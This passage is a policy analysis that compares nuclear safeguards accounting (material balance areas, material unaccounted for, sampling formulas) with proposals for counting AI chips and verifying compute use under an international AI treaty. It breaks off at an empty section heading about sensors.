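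Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips rather than data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, while only a few companies make the chips. Developers may also learn to use many data centers as one. These are good reasons to make the quantity test the main part of the definition and use the list only for large buildings that do not yet have their chips.

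### A quantity test

The H100-equivalent is the AI counterpart of the effective kilogram in nuclear safeguards. MIRI specifies a 16-bit number format for it, which removes the executive order's ambiguity about number format.

The effective kilogram squares the enrichment of uranium, so material closer to weapons use counts for much more, whereas the H100-equivalent only adds up chip speed. A thousand H100s on a fast network can train a much larger model than a thousand on separate desks, but both groups count as 1,000 H100-equivalents. The connection test therefore has to account for how the chips are networked.

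This arrangement is weaker than the nuclear one. Enrichment is a physical property of the uranium, and raising it takes a plant and a lot of time. A technician can rewire a network in an afternoon or reconfigure it through software. If an agreement counted only chips that were connected on the day of the inspection, an operator could disconnect them the day before. Counting everything in one place, as MIRI does, avoids this problem within a building. The EU's 500-kilowatt test also avoids it, but covers many data centers with no AI chips. Clusters spread across several buildings are harder, because only the connection test groups them together.

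### Customary use

An AI agreement should not copy the word "customarily" from paragraph 106, because it could exempt a cluster that is large only briefly. If a laboratory has extra plutonium for a week, the plutonium still appears in the state's accounts and still has to go somewhere, but a few days of extra computing could be the whole violation. At MIRI's assumed speed, an operator could rent 1,000 H100s, pass 10²⁴ operations in 12 days and then return the chips. A cluster should count from the moment it passes the threshold, as it does in MIRI's draft.

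A cluster near the threshold could gain and lose facility status every time a server went for repair. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal offers a useful way to avoid this. A company that had reported a cluster or a large training run would have had to confirm, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing further to report. Its duties would have begun immediately but ended only after almost two years. Nuclear safeguards similarly continue to apply well after a reactor closes.

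### A lighter class for small holdings

MIRI's draft has no equivalent of the location outside facilities. Owners of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents have no duty to declare them, although states must make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Above 16, the full regime applies. Large data centers can stay where they are, under private ownership, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. Nuclear law, by contrast, lets a university keep a few kilograms of natural uranium on its own premises.

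A lighter class for AI could use a declaration modeled on the nuclear one for small places. The owner would give a name and address, the number and type of chips, and a general description of the work, without floor plans or network diagrams. Inspectors might visit once a year.

If annual visits were the only check, the lighter class could cover only clusters of 17 to 32 H100s. At MIRI's assumed speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations in a year, so 32 of them would need a whole year to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations. A larger cluster could start and finish the run between two visits. If the limit were 10²⁶, as in the executive order's reporting rule, the same calculation would allow up to about 3,200 chips. The right size for the class depends on the limit in the agreement and cannot be derived from the nuclear thresholds.

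Better monitoring technology could enlarge the lighter class. MIRI would require chips to be moved because today's chips cannot securely report how they are used, but it thinks two to five years of development might make this possible. Owners of a few hundred chips could then keep them, and the chips would provide evidence between visits. A lighter class would also need a rule for adding up one owner's chips. Scher and Thiergart considered leaving out data centers with few AI chips, but concluded that even relatively small ones might need monitoring because several sets of about 5,000 chips could together do a large training run.

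### Ordinary goods in mixed use

One objection to calling every set of 17 chips a facility is that it would put thousands of harmless businesses under an arms-control regime. AI chips are commercial products with many uses. Film studios, weather services, hospitals and banks buy them, and a single chip may do scientific work and train a model on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI (the most capable models).

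Part of the objection applies to uranium too. Nearly everything under nuclear safeguards is in commercial or scientific use, and paragraph 106 covers a location whatever its purpose. A definition based on purpose would be easy to evade, because an owner could always claim a harmless one. Some material can be released from safeguards for non-nuclear uses, such as alloys or ceramics, but only after the state and the agency have agreed on the circumstances. That exception suits material that is difficult to recover from a finished product, whereas a chip in a film studio's server can switch to training a model as soon as someone loads the software.

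The number of clusters is a more serious problem than the principle. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), enough for about 880,000 clusters of 17. The true number of clusters must be far smaller, because large companies own much of the stock, but the IAEA carries out only about 3,000 field verifications a year. Without the lighter class, an agreement with a very low threshold would not have enough inspectors.

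Enough gaming PCs in one building might also count as a covered cluster. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so between 48 and 160 consumer machines would equal 16 H100s. A games studio or a large internet café could have that many. Whether they counted would depend on the definition of "AI chips". Article II includes chips designed primarily for AI and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, but MIRI leaves the precise definition to an annex. The annex should probably name chip models or set a minimum speed per chip, since otherwise the threshold would cover the household and personal users whom MIRI says it wants to leave out.

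### A threshold that ages

Nuclear drafters could set a threshold of one effective kilogram in 1972 and keep it, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. Computing thresholds go out of date within a few years, as the executive order's did. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 in Memphis became the first site to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, nine days before the Commerce Department published its proposal, and that about 25 sites had reached that size by early June 2026. In under two years, a definition meant for a handful of exceptional clusters had come to describe an ordinary large data center.

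Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If 2.5-fold growth lasted five years, quarterly additions would become almost 100 times larger. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Better chips also make small owners more likely to reach the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That averages about 2.5 per chip, so seven of them pass MIRI's threshold. If a single chip reaches 17 H100-equivalents, it will count as a covered cluster on its own.

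Raw speed also leaves out part of the improvement. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal in the work they can do.

As algorithms improve, a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models would have to lower its threshold, even though better chips would already be making the threshold more of a nuisance to ordinary owners. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a given amount of computing rapidly become more capable as developers improve their methods and data. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a better model in 2030 than it does now. The Commerce Department expected to revise its thresholds in a way that might limit the number of companies covered,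 which would mean raising them, while MIRI discusses a cut to eight.

Drafters could partly solve the ageing problem by treating faster chips and better algorithms separately. Measuring clusters in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips. To account for better algorithms, drafters could define the cluster threshold by training time, for example as the largest cluster that would need two years to reach the training limit. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s matches this definition at a training limit of 10²⁴. If better algorithms led the parties to cut the limit to 10²³, the threshold would fall to 1.6 H100s without a separate negotiation. That single cut would bring the threshold down to the level of consumer hardware, where an agreement based on counting chips might stop being practical.

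Somebody would still have to change the limit. The executive order told the Commerce Department to update its definitions regularly, which is easy inside one government. MIRI would give the power to the treaty's agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest that such numbers might belong outside the main text, as inspection details do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear safeguards offer a discouraging precedent, because states accepted the modified Code 3.1 one at a time and Iran later stopped applying it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. Its parties can amend the lists of controlled chemicals through a simplified procedure that binds all of them, as they did in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents. That change affected very few legitimate businesses, but lowering a chip threshold could bring in thousands, so governments would probably want to limit how far the agency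 could move it each year.

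## How does a material balance area work?

A material balance area is the area covered by a single account of nuclear material. The operator records the opening stock, adds deliveries, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with a measurement of everything on hand. The IAEA checks this account to find out whether all the material is still there.

These accounts are central to the 1972 model agreement, which *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Under paragraph 29, material accountancy is a measure of "fundamental importance", and seals and cameras complement it. Paragraph 30 requires the agency to state, as its technical conclusion, how much material was unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

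### An area that people can measure

Under paragraph 110, a material balance area can be any area, in or outside a facility, where somebody can determine the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer in or out and, whenever necessary, the stock inside, known as the physical inventory. The paragraph does not mention walls, ownership or size. A few rooms in different buildings can qualify as one area if staff weigh everything that enters and leaves them, but a locked building does not qualify if material can leave through an unmetered pipe.

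According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), most facilities have only one material balance area, so the facility and the area coincide. Large manufacturing and reprocessing plants often need two or more.

The boundary determines what a government must report. Any nuclear material that crosses it goes into an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which it crossed. Movements inside the area need no report, so a fuel factory with a single area can move uranium powder from one workshop to another without telling the agency. The main exceptions are changes to the material itself. A reactor uses up uranium and produces plutonium without the fuel leaving the building, and the operator has to enter both changes in the account. Nobody can weigh the new plutonium in the fuel rods, so the operator calculates the amount from the power the reactor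 has generated.

### Drawing the boundary

The IAEA chooses the material balance areas for its own accounts when it examines a plant's design information. It must use the criteria in paragraph 46(b), which the IAEA glossary quotes in full. A state can divide these areas into smaller ones for its national accounts.

The size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can account for the material in it. A 1% measurement error matters little in a laboratory with a kilogram of plutonium, but a great deal in a plant that handles tonnes. The agency should also use containment, meaning the walls, tanks and containers that stop material from moving unseen. If a thick-walled processing hall has only two openings, inspectors can put the boundary at the wall and watch the openings.

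The agency may also combine several areas into one, whether they are "at a facility or at distinct sites", if it determines that this is consistent with its verification requirements. ("Sites" has its everyday meaning here, since the legal definition dates only from 1997.) One account can then cover buildings many kilometres apart, but transfers between those buildings become internal movements, which the government no longer reports. Combining areas therefore makes most sense where quantities are small or where inspectors can follow the transfers in some other way.

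Finally, a government can ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then account for the material by measuring what enters and leaves the step, without studying the machinery in between.

A material balance can show that nothing went missing, but not everything the operator did with the material. In an enrichment plant, the total weight of uranium would balance even if the operator had secretly enriched some of it far beyond the declared level. Inspectors therefore also need to see the machines. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA uses limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, look around, take samples and check seals, under rules that protect the technology.

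### Measurement points and the catch-all area

A key measurement point is a place where nuclear material is in a measurable form, such as a tank at the entrance to a plant or a store for finished fuel. Some of these points are used to measure flows across the boundary, and others to measure the stock inside.

Key measurement points are one kind of strategic point. At other strategic points, the agency may keep a camera or a seal without measuring anything. The facility attachment limits routine inspections to strategic points, so inspectors can verify a large plant without walking through all of it, provided that the points cover every route by which material could leave.

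A state can group many locations outside facilities that hold small amounts of nuclear material into one catch-all material balance area. The area may span the whole country, even if it contains only a few storerooms. For example, a hospital in one city and a university in another can share an account, and each is often a key measurement point within it. The inventory list gives the batches at each point, so the agency knows where each batch should be.

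### Closing the account

The operator closes the account by taking a physical inventory, typically once a year at large plants. The difference between the books and the stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. MUF is positive when staff find less than the book inventory and negative when they find more.

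For example, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo published a balance for the part of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant that handles plutonium after separation. That part began 2007 with 737 kg of plutonium, and the plant separated another 1,880 kg during the year, for a total of 2,617 kg. The inventory at the end of December was 2,612 kg. Small entries for waste, discards, radioactive decay and material unaccounted for (MUF) make up the difference of about 5 kg.

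A small MUF is reassuring only if the measurements are good. The IAEA therefore tests each MUF against its standard deviation, which is how far measurement errors alone would typically move it from zero. The IAEA estimates the standard deviation by combining the measurement errors in all four parts of the equation.

### Counting pieces and weighing powder

At an item facility, all the nuclear material stays in separate pieces that nobody alters. Most reactors, critical facilities and fuel stores are item facilities. Inspectors count and identify the fuel assemblies and check that they are intact. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If it is not, the agency investigates whether the records contain a mistake or something has happened to a fuel assembly.

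Bulk handling facilities, such as fuel factories and conversion, enrichment and reprocessing plants, handle nuclear material as a powder, liquid or gas. Every weighing and chemical analysis has an error, and some material sticks to the equipment, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, even if the operator is honest and competent. The IAEA handbook states that MUF is not in itself an indication of diversion, but is an estimate of the quantity that might have been available for diversion.

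One facility can contain both kinds of area. For a fuel factory, the handbook suggests one area for incoming material, one for the process and one for finished fuel. The finished fuel can then go into an item account with no measurement error, and weighing problems affect only the process area.

### How much loss is significant?

The IAEA judges how serious a loss of nuclear material would be using the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses.

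In 1977, the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards proposed numbers for significant quantities, detection times and detection probabilities. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, and did not intend them as requirements. But they have become the usual standard for judging safeguards.

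The agency also has standard values for the expected uncertainty when an operator closes a balance. It set them in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. Dividing the significant quantity by each value gives the amount of material at which one standard deviation equals one significant quantity.

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Amount at which one standard deviation equals one significant quantity |
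|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 37.5 tonnes of uranium-235, contained in about 5,300 tonnes of natural uranium |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 25 tonnes of uranium-235, contained in 625 tonnes of uranium at 4% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1,600 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 800 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 200 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 32 kg of plutonium |

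Plutonium plants reach the limit much sooner than uranium plants, partly because a bomb needs so little plutonium. Scrap and waste are an even bigger problem because they are impure and hard to measure.

### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year, with the expected uncertainty of 1%. The standard deviation is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nothing is missing, measurement error will produce an apparent loss of more than 80 kg in about one year out of six.

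The agency has to decide how large a MUF should trigger an investigation. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest years, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. (The factor comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that combined measurement errors usually follow.) A true loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

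smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 3.29 standard deviations, or about 33 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than no loss would. The glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate, and at that lower rate the reliably detectable loss rises to about 318 kg.

The IAEA once used the 3.29 formula to set a more modest target for large plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT that put the target for Rokkasho at 246 kg. The agency later stopped using the target. Lyman suggests dropping it could have been a way to hide how poorly conventional accountancy performs, though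 others saw it as an attempt to raise the standard.

Lyman also argues that the agency should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, as airports do. This would not help much at the scale of the example plant, where an alarm set to catch 95% of 8 kg losses would also go off in about 94% of years when no material was diverted. Inspectors would soon stop taking it seriously. It is harder to rebut Lyman's broader point that, if dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium could disappear within the measurement error in the accounts, the agency needs strong evidence from other sources before it can say that none is missing.

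### Discrepancies that took years to explain

Lyman's main example is a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, which opened in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was probably inside the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and measure the contents directly. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the problem public, then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

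When one material balance area ships material to another, the sender's figure and the receiver's measurement often differ, and the operator records a shipper/receiver difference. The sender to a reprocessing plant is usually a reactor, whose operator calculates the plutonium content instead of measuring it. In January 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the reactor operators had calculated. That was about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. Some months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal casings of the spent fuel, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

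Accountancy revealed a real loss at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, but slowly. A pipe feeding one of the tanks used for accountancy leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and several safety instruments were not working. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an odd shipper/receiver difference in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the plant confirmed the leak a month later. Nothing was stolen, but a theft would have taken just as long to notice.

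Small discrepancies can also add up. CNIC's *Data*, which covers Japan's plutonium in 2004, reports a yearly MUF below one significant quantity but notes that several such years together might exceed one. Random errors tend to cancel over time, but a scale that always reads slightly low produces a shortfall every year, as does someone who removes a little plutonium each year. The IAEA therefore adds up MUF over several periods and looks for trends, though a trend alone doesn't show whether the scale or the operator is at fault.

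### Smaller areas and more frequent balances

Dividing a plant into smaller areas helps inspectors locate a loss and keeps large stocks of finished material out of the process area's balance. However, dividing one production line into consecutive stages does not reduce the flow through each stage. In the example plant, each stage would still process 8,000 kg a year, and a 1% error would still be 80 kg. Dividing the plant into parallel lines does reduce the flow through each area, but a careful diverter could take a little from every line. Each new boundary also needs its own measurements, which cost money and interrupt work.

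More frequent balances make a sudden loss easier to detect. If the example plant closed its material balance every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg. At the same 1% uncertainty, the standard deviation would be 6.7 kg and the reliably detectable loss about 22 kg, less than three significant quantities. The real figure would be higher, because the operator would have to estimate the plutonium still in tanks and pipes each month. The IAEA calls this approach near real time accountancy when the operator keeps detailed data on every item and supplies them almost immediately.

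The IAEA estimates that plutonium compounds can be turned into bomb components in one to three weeks, so even a perfectly accurate annual balance could come far too late. But monthly balances are much less effective against slow diversion. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 0.67 kg a month, which is a tenth of the monthly standard deviation, so no single balance would stand out.

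Thorp had the technology for frequent balances. In 2001, its operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, wrote that near real time accountancy was fully operational there. After the leak, the operator wrote in its review that the accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Frequent data are useful only if somebody checks them and is ready to act on them.

### Seals, cameras and random checks

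Containment and surveillance reduce the number of measurements inspectors have to repeat. Once inspectors have verified a container of plutonium, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal and the container are intact at the next visit, the contents should be unchanged, and the inspectors don't have to measure them again. Some seals have an electronic circuit that records every opening, and others are tags with unique markings. Cameras and radiation detectors at doorways help to show that nothing left by an unmeasured route. The agency calls the result continuity of knowledge. At a reactor that runs for 18 months between refuellings, for example, inspectors can leave the sealed core out of their yearly inventory check and verify the fuel when the operator next opens it.

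Inspectors also have to consider that the operator's books may be false. They remeasure a random sample of items, and the glossary gives a formula for how many:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number a diverter would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a diverter would have to empty four. Inspectors must then check 44 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones, or 16 for a 50% chance. If the diverter instead takes 80 grams from every can, every can inspectors check will be affected, but their instrument must be precise enough to detect that 4% is missing. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many items and precise measurements on a few.

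A state could also pass an inspection by borrowing material from another plant for the day, so that inspectors count the same uranium twice. A correct balance in one area does not rule this out. The agency can guard against it by inspecting both plants at about the same time, sealing material as it counts it, or arriving at short notice on random dates.

A broken seal or a failed camera does not prove that anything is missing. To find out, inspectors have to measure the material again. This is straightforward for a store of numbered fuel assemblies, but for plutonium in bulk form the new measurement is subject to the same error as the original.

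## Can AI compute be balanced like nuclear material?

In an AI data center, only the chips can be accounted for the way a reactor operator accounts for fuel, because they are solid objects that inspectors can count. The computing time they supply is lost if the operator does not use it as it passes. The models and other files they produce can be copied by anyone with access, leaving the originals in place. One objection to nuclear-style inspection of AI, that computing power is not a substance and so cannot be balanced, is therefore only partly true.

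### Counting the chips

Inspectors could treat chips like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, which are separate items that should all be accounted for. Suppose a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships out 2,000. Its books then show 103,000. If staff count only 102,900 chips, then 100 are missing.

At a plutonium plant, measurement error would hide a gap of 0.1%. Counting chips involves no such error, so either the records are wrong or the chips are somewhere else. The gap also matters because a hundred H100s are more than six times the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty and could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

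Checking serial numbers makes the account much stronger than counting chips alone. If inspectors only counted, an operator missing 100 chips could borrow 100 from another data center for the day. With lists of serial numbers, inspectors can notice the same chips in two places. They can also identify which 100 chips are missing and ask who last handled them.

People can move a serial-number sticker from one machine to another. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the defendants allegedly set out non-working replica servers, bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the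 inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A stronger check, called attestation, is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with a secret key built into the hardware.

Inspectors could test a sample of the chips, because the sampling formula from nuclear safeguards also works for chips. If 100 out of 103,000 chips were missing or fake, inspectors would need to check about 2,345 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 100. This is a lot of work for one visit, but software could do most of it if the chips were running.

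Repairs make chips harder to account for. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and the 100 missing chips might be faulty ones that staff had replaced in less than three months without recording it. The rate comes from about five replacements a year, so it could be quite different elsewhere. Repairs would also make seals less useful than they are at a fuel store. If inspectors sealed every 72-GPU rack, technicians might have to break up to 450 of about 1,400 seals each year.

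A dishonest operator could remove a working chip from the accounts by reporting it as broken and scrapped. Nuclear law deals with the same problem by ending safeguards on material only when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, diluted until it is unusable, or made practically impossible to recover. An AI agreement could require operators to destroy scrapped chips in front of an inspector or a camera.

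Every resale should appear as a decrease in the seller's account and an increase in the buyer's, but today's rules do not require this. Chips often pass from the designer to a server builder, then to a distributor and a reseller. Under US export law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has records of what companies shipped but generally not of current stocks, because its ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Data centers with "validated end user" status are an exception and must report twice a year. For most exported chips, the US government therefore knows the receipts in the balance but little about the removals or the closing stock.

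Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 of the IAEA's verification tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. Nuclear operators submit a physical inventory listing after taking stock. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential hardware inventory report that lists a data center's chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low, compared with medium for voluntary reporting by AI developers and high for a shared database of news and other public information.

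The rating is low mostly because no international body has the power to demand such reports. A treaty that created one would remove that obstacle. The length of the list looks like a more lasting problem. A chip account needs to list only the chips, and an operator who also had to itemise every network switch and cooling unit would make many harmless mistakes that inspectors would then have to investigate.

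### Where sold chips end up

Some rough chip accounts already exist, and they do not balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes these figures from press reporting. The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Nobody has proved that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Still, serial numbers would make a gap this large easy to detect. If inspectors asked to see five of the imported chips at random, they would have a 90% chance of asking for a missing one.

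Trade statistics have a similar mismatch between sender and receiver. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how the two customs services classify goods or record transit shipments, so the mismatch is weaker evidence than a missing serial number.

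Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by how much each probably sells.

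The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists notice somewhere between 10% and 80% of it. Two earlier estimates are broadly compatible with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

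An agreement would also start without a reliable opening inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but only about 15% to specific buildings. A government with access to sales records could do much better, but states would still have to declare most of the existing stock themselves.

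New chips would be much easier to track than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. They think inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, the parties to a treaty could stop production at the few plants involved. The parties could therefore have good records of new chips long before they had good records of existing ones.

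Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap way to check accounts between inspections. A regulator would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald also describe location checks, in which a chip sends a signed reply to a server at a known address. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply means the chip cannot be far away.

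Researchers have tried a simple version of this on H100s, and Nvidia is building its own. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The method does not work while a chip is in a box, and an owner could use unusually fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. Inspectors also could not use it to learn what the chip was computing.

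### A ceiling on computing time

For computing time, inspectors can calculate only the most work that the chips could have done. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 30 days has this ceiling:

100,000 chips × 990 trillion operations a second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

Inspectors would subtract the work the operator declared and could prove. If the declared work explained 95% of the ceiling, the remaining 5% would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or almost thirteen training runs at a limit of 10²⁴. To leave less than one forbidden run unexplained, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6% of the ceiling.

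An honest operator could not do that by declaring only useful work, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips can run at anything from under 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the software, and that companies commonly reach about half in training. If our example cluster ran at half speed, 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would be unexplained in an ordinary month, enough for 128 forbidden runs.

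The Tokai plutonium plant in the previous section had a similar problem, but any plutonium missing from its account would still exist somewhere, and the operator could eventually clean out the gloveboxes and measure what was inside. Computing time can't be measured afterward in this way. Once the month is over, an unaccounted hour in which the chips sat idle looks the same in the records as one in which they trained a forbidden model, unless someone recorded evidence while the chips were running.

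Unused computing time also adds up from month to month, whereas random measurement errors tend to cancel. Closing the account every day would not solve this, because an operator can save a half-trained model and continue the next day. With a 5% gap, about 4 × 10²³ operations would go unexplained each day, which is below the limit, but the operator would pass 10²⁴ on the third day. Even 1% of the cluster's time is equivalent to 1,000 hidden H100s, which could finish the run in about 12 days.

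The ceiling also depends on the number format, as the American thresholds did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peaks for Nvidia's A100, an older chip, which range from 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. On that chip, an operator could declare 16-bit work for half the month and run hidden 8-bit work for the other half, and the hidden operations alone would equal the 16-bit ceiling for the whole month. The agreement would therefore have to name a format, as MIRI does, and also say how operations in other formats count towards the limit on training.

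### Explaining the hours

Baker and colleagues start from a framework that the IAEA uses and divide the work of an AI inspectorate into four tasks. The nuclear counterparts in the last column are rough and are not part of their framework.

| What inspectors would check | Baker and colleagues' name for it | Rough nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The declared models and outputs really came from the declared work | Model and output histories | Measuring declared material |
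| The declared work obeyed the rules | Evaluations | Checking that enrichment stayed within the agreed level |
| Declared clusters did no other large jobs | Compute accounting | Looking for undeclared enrichment in a declared plant |
| There are no undeclared clusters | Data center detection | Looking for undeclared plants |

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the check that is easiest to evade, so an agreement is only about as strong as that check. Compute accounting is meant to deal with the ceiling problem. Baker and colleagues limit it to large jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and warn that small jobs could go undetected within the margin of error. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is far below that scale, so Baker and colleagues' methods would need to be much more precise to enforce it.

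They describe three ways of doing the accounting, all of which use devices outside the chips. Inspectors could count the hours in which chips were active and work out how many of those hours the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × achievable efficiency)

Our example cluster has 72 million chip-hours in a month. Suppose its operator declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the best achievable efficiency is 50%, the run needed about 56 million chip-hours, and the other 16 million would have been enough for 28 forbidden runs. If inspectors believe the best achievable efficiency is 40%, the run would appear to need about 70 million chip-hours, nearly the whole month's total. A dishonest operator would therefore want inspectors to underestimate the achievable efficiency.

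Baker and colleagues advise inspectors to assume high efficiency, which would leave some honest but inefficient operators with hours they cannot explain. They suggest helping those operators improve their software. This seems practical for a few large AI companies, but much less so for hundreds of universities and small firms.

Another method is to estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use. Chips sometimes repeat a calculation because redoing it is faster than fetching the stored result, so inspectors would have to cap how much repetition an operator could claim. The remaining method compares the pattern of a chip's power use and network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Any hours that didn't match would need an explanation.

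### What the sensors can detect

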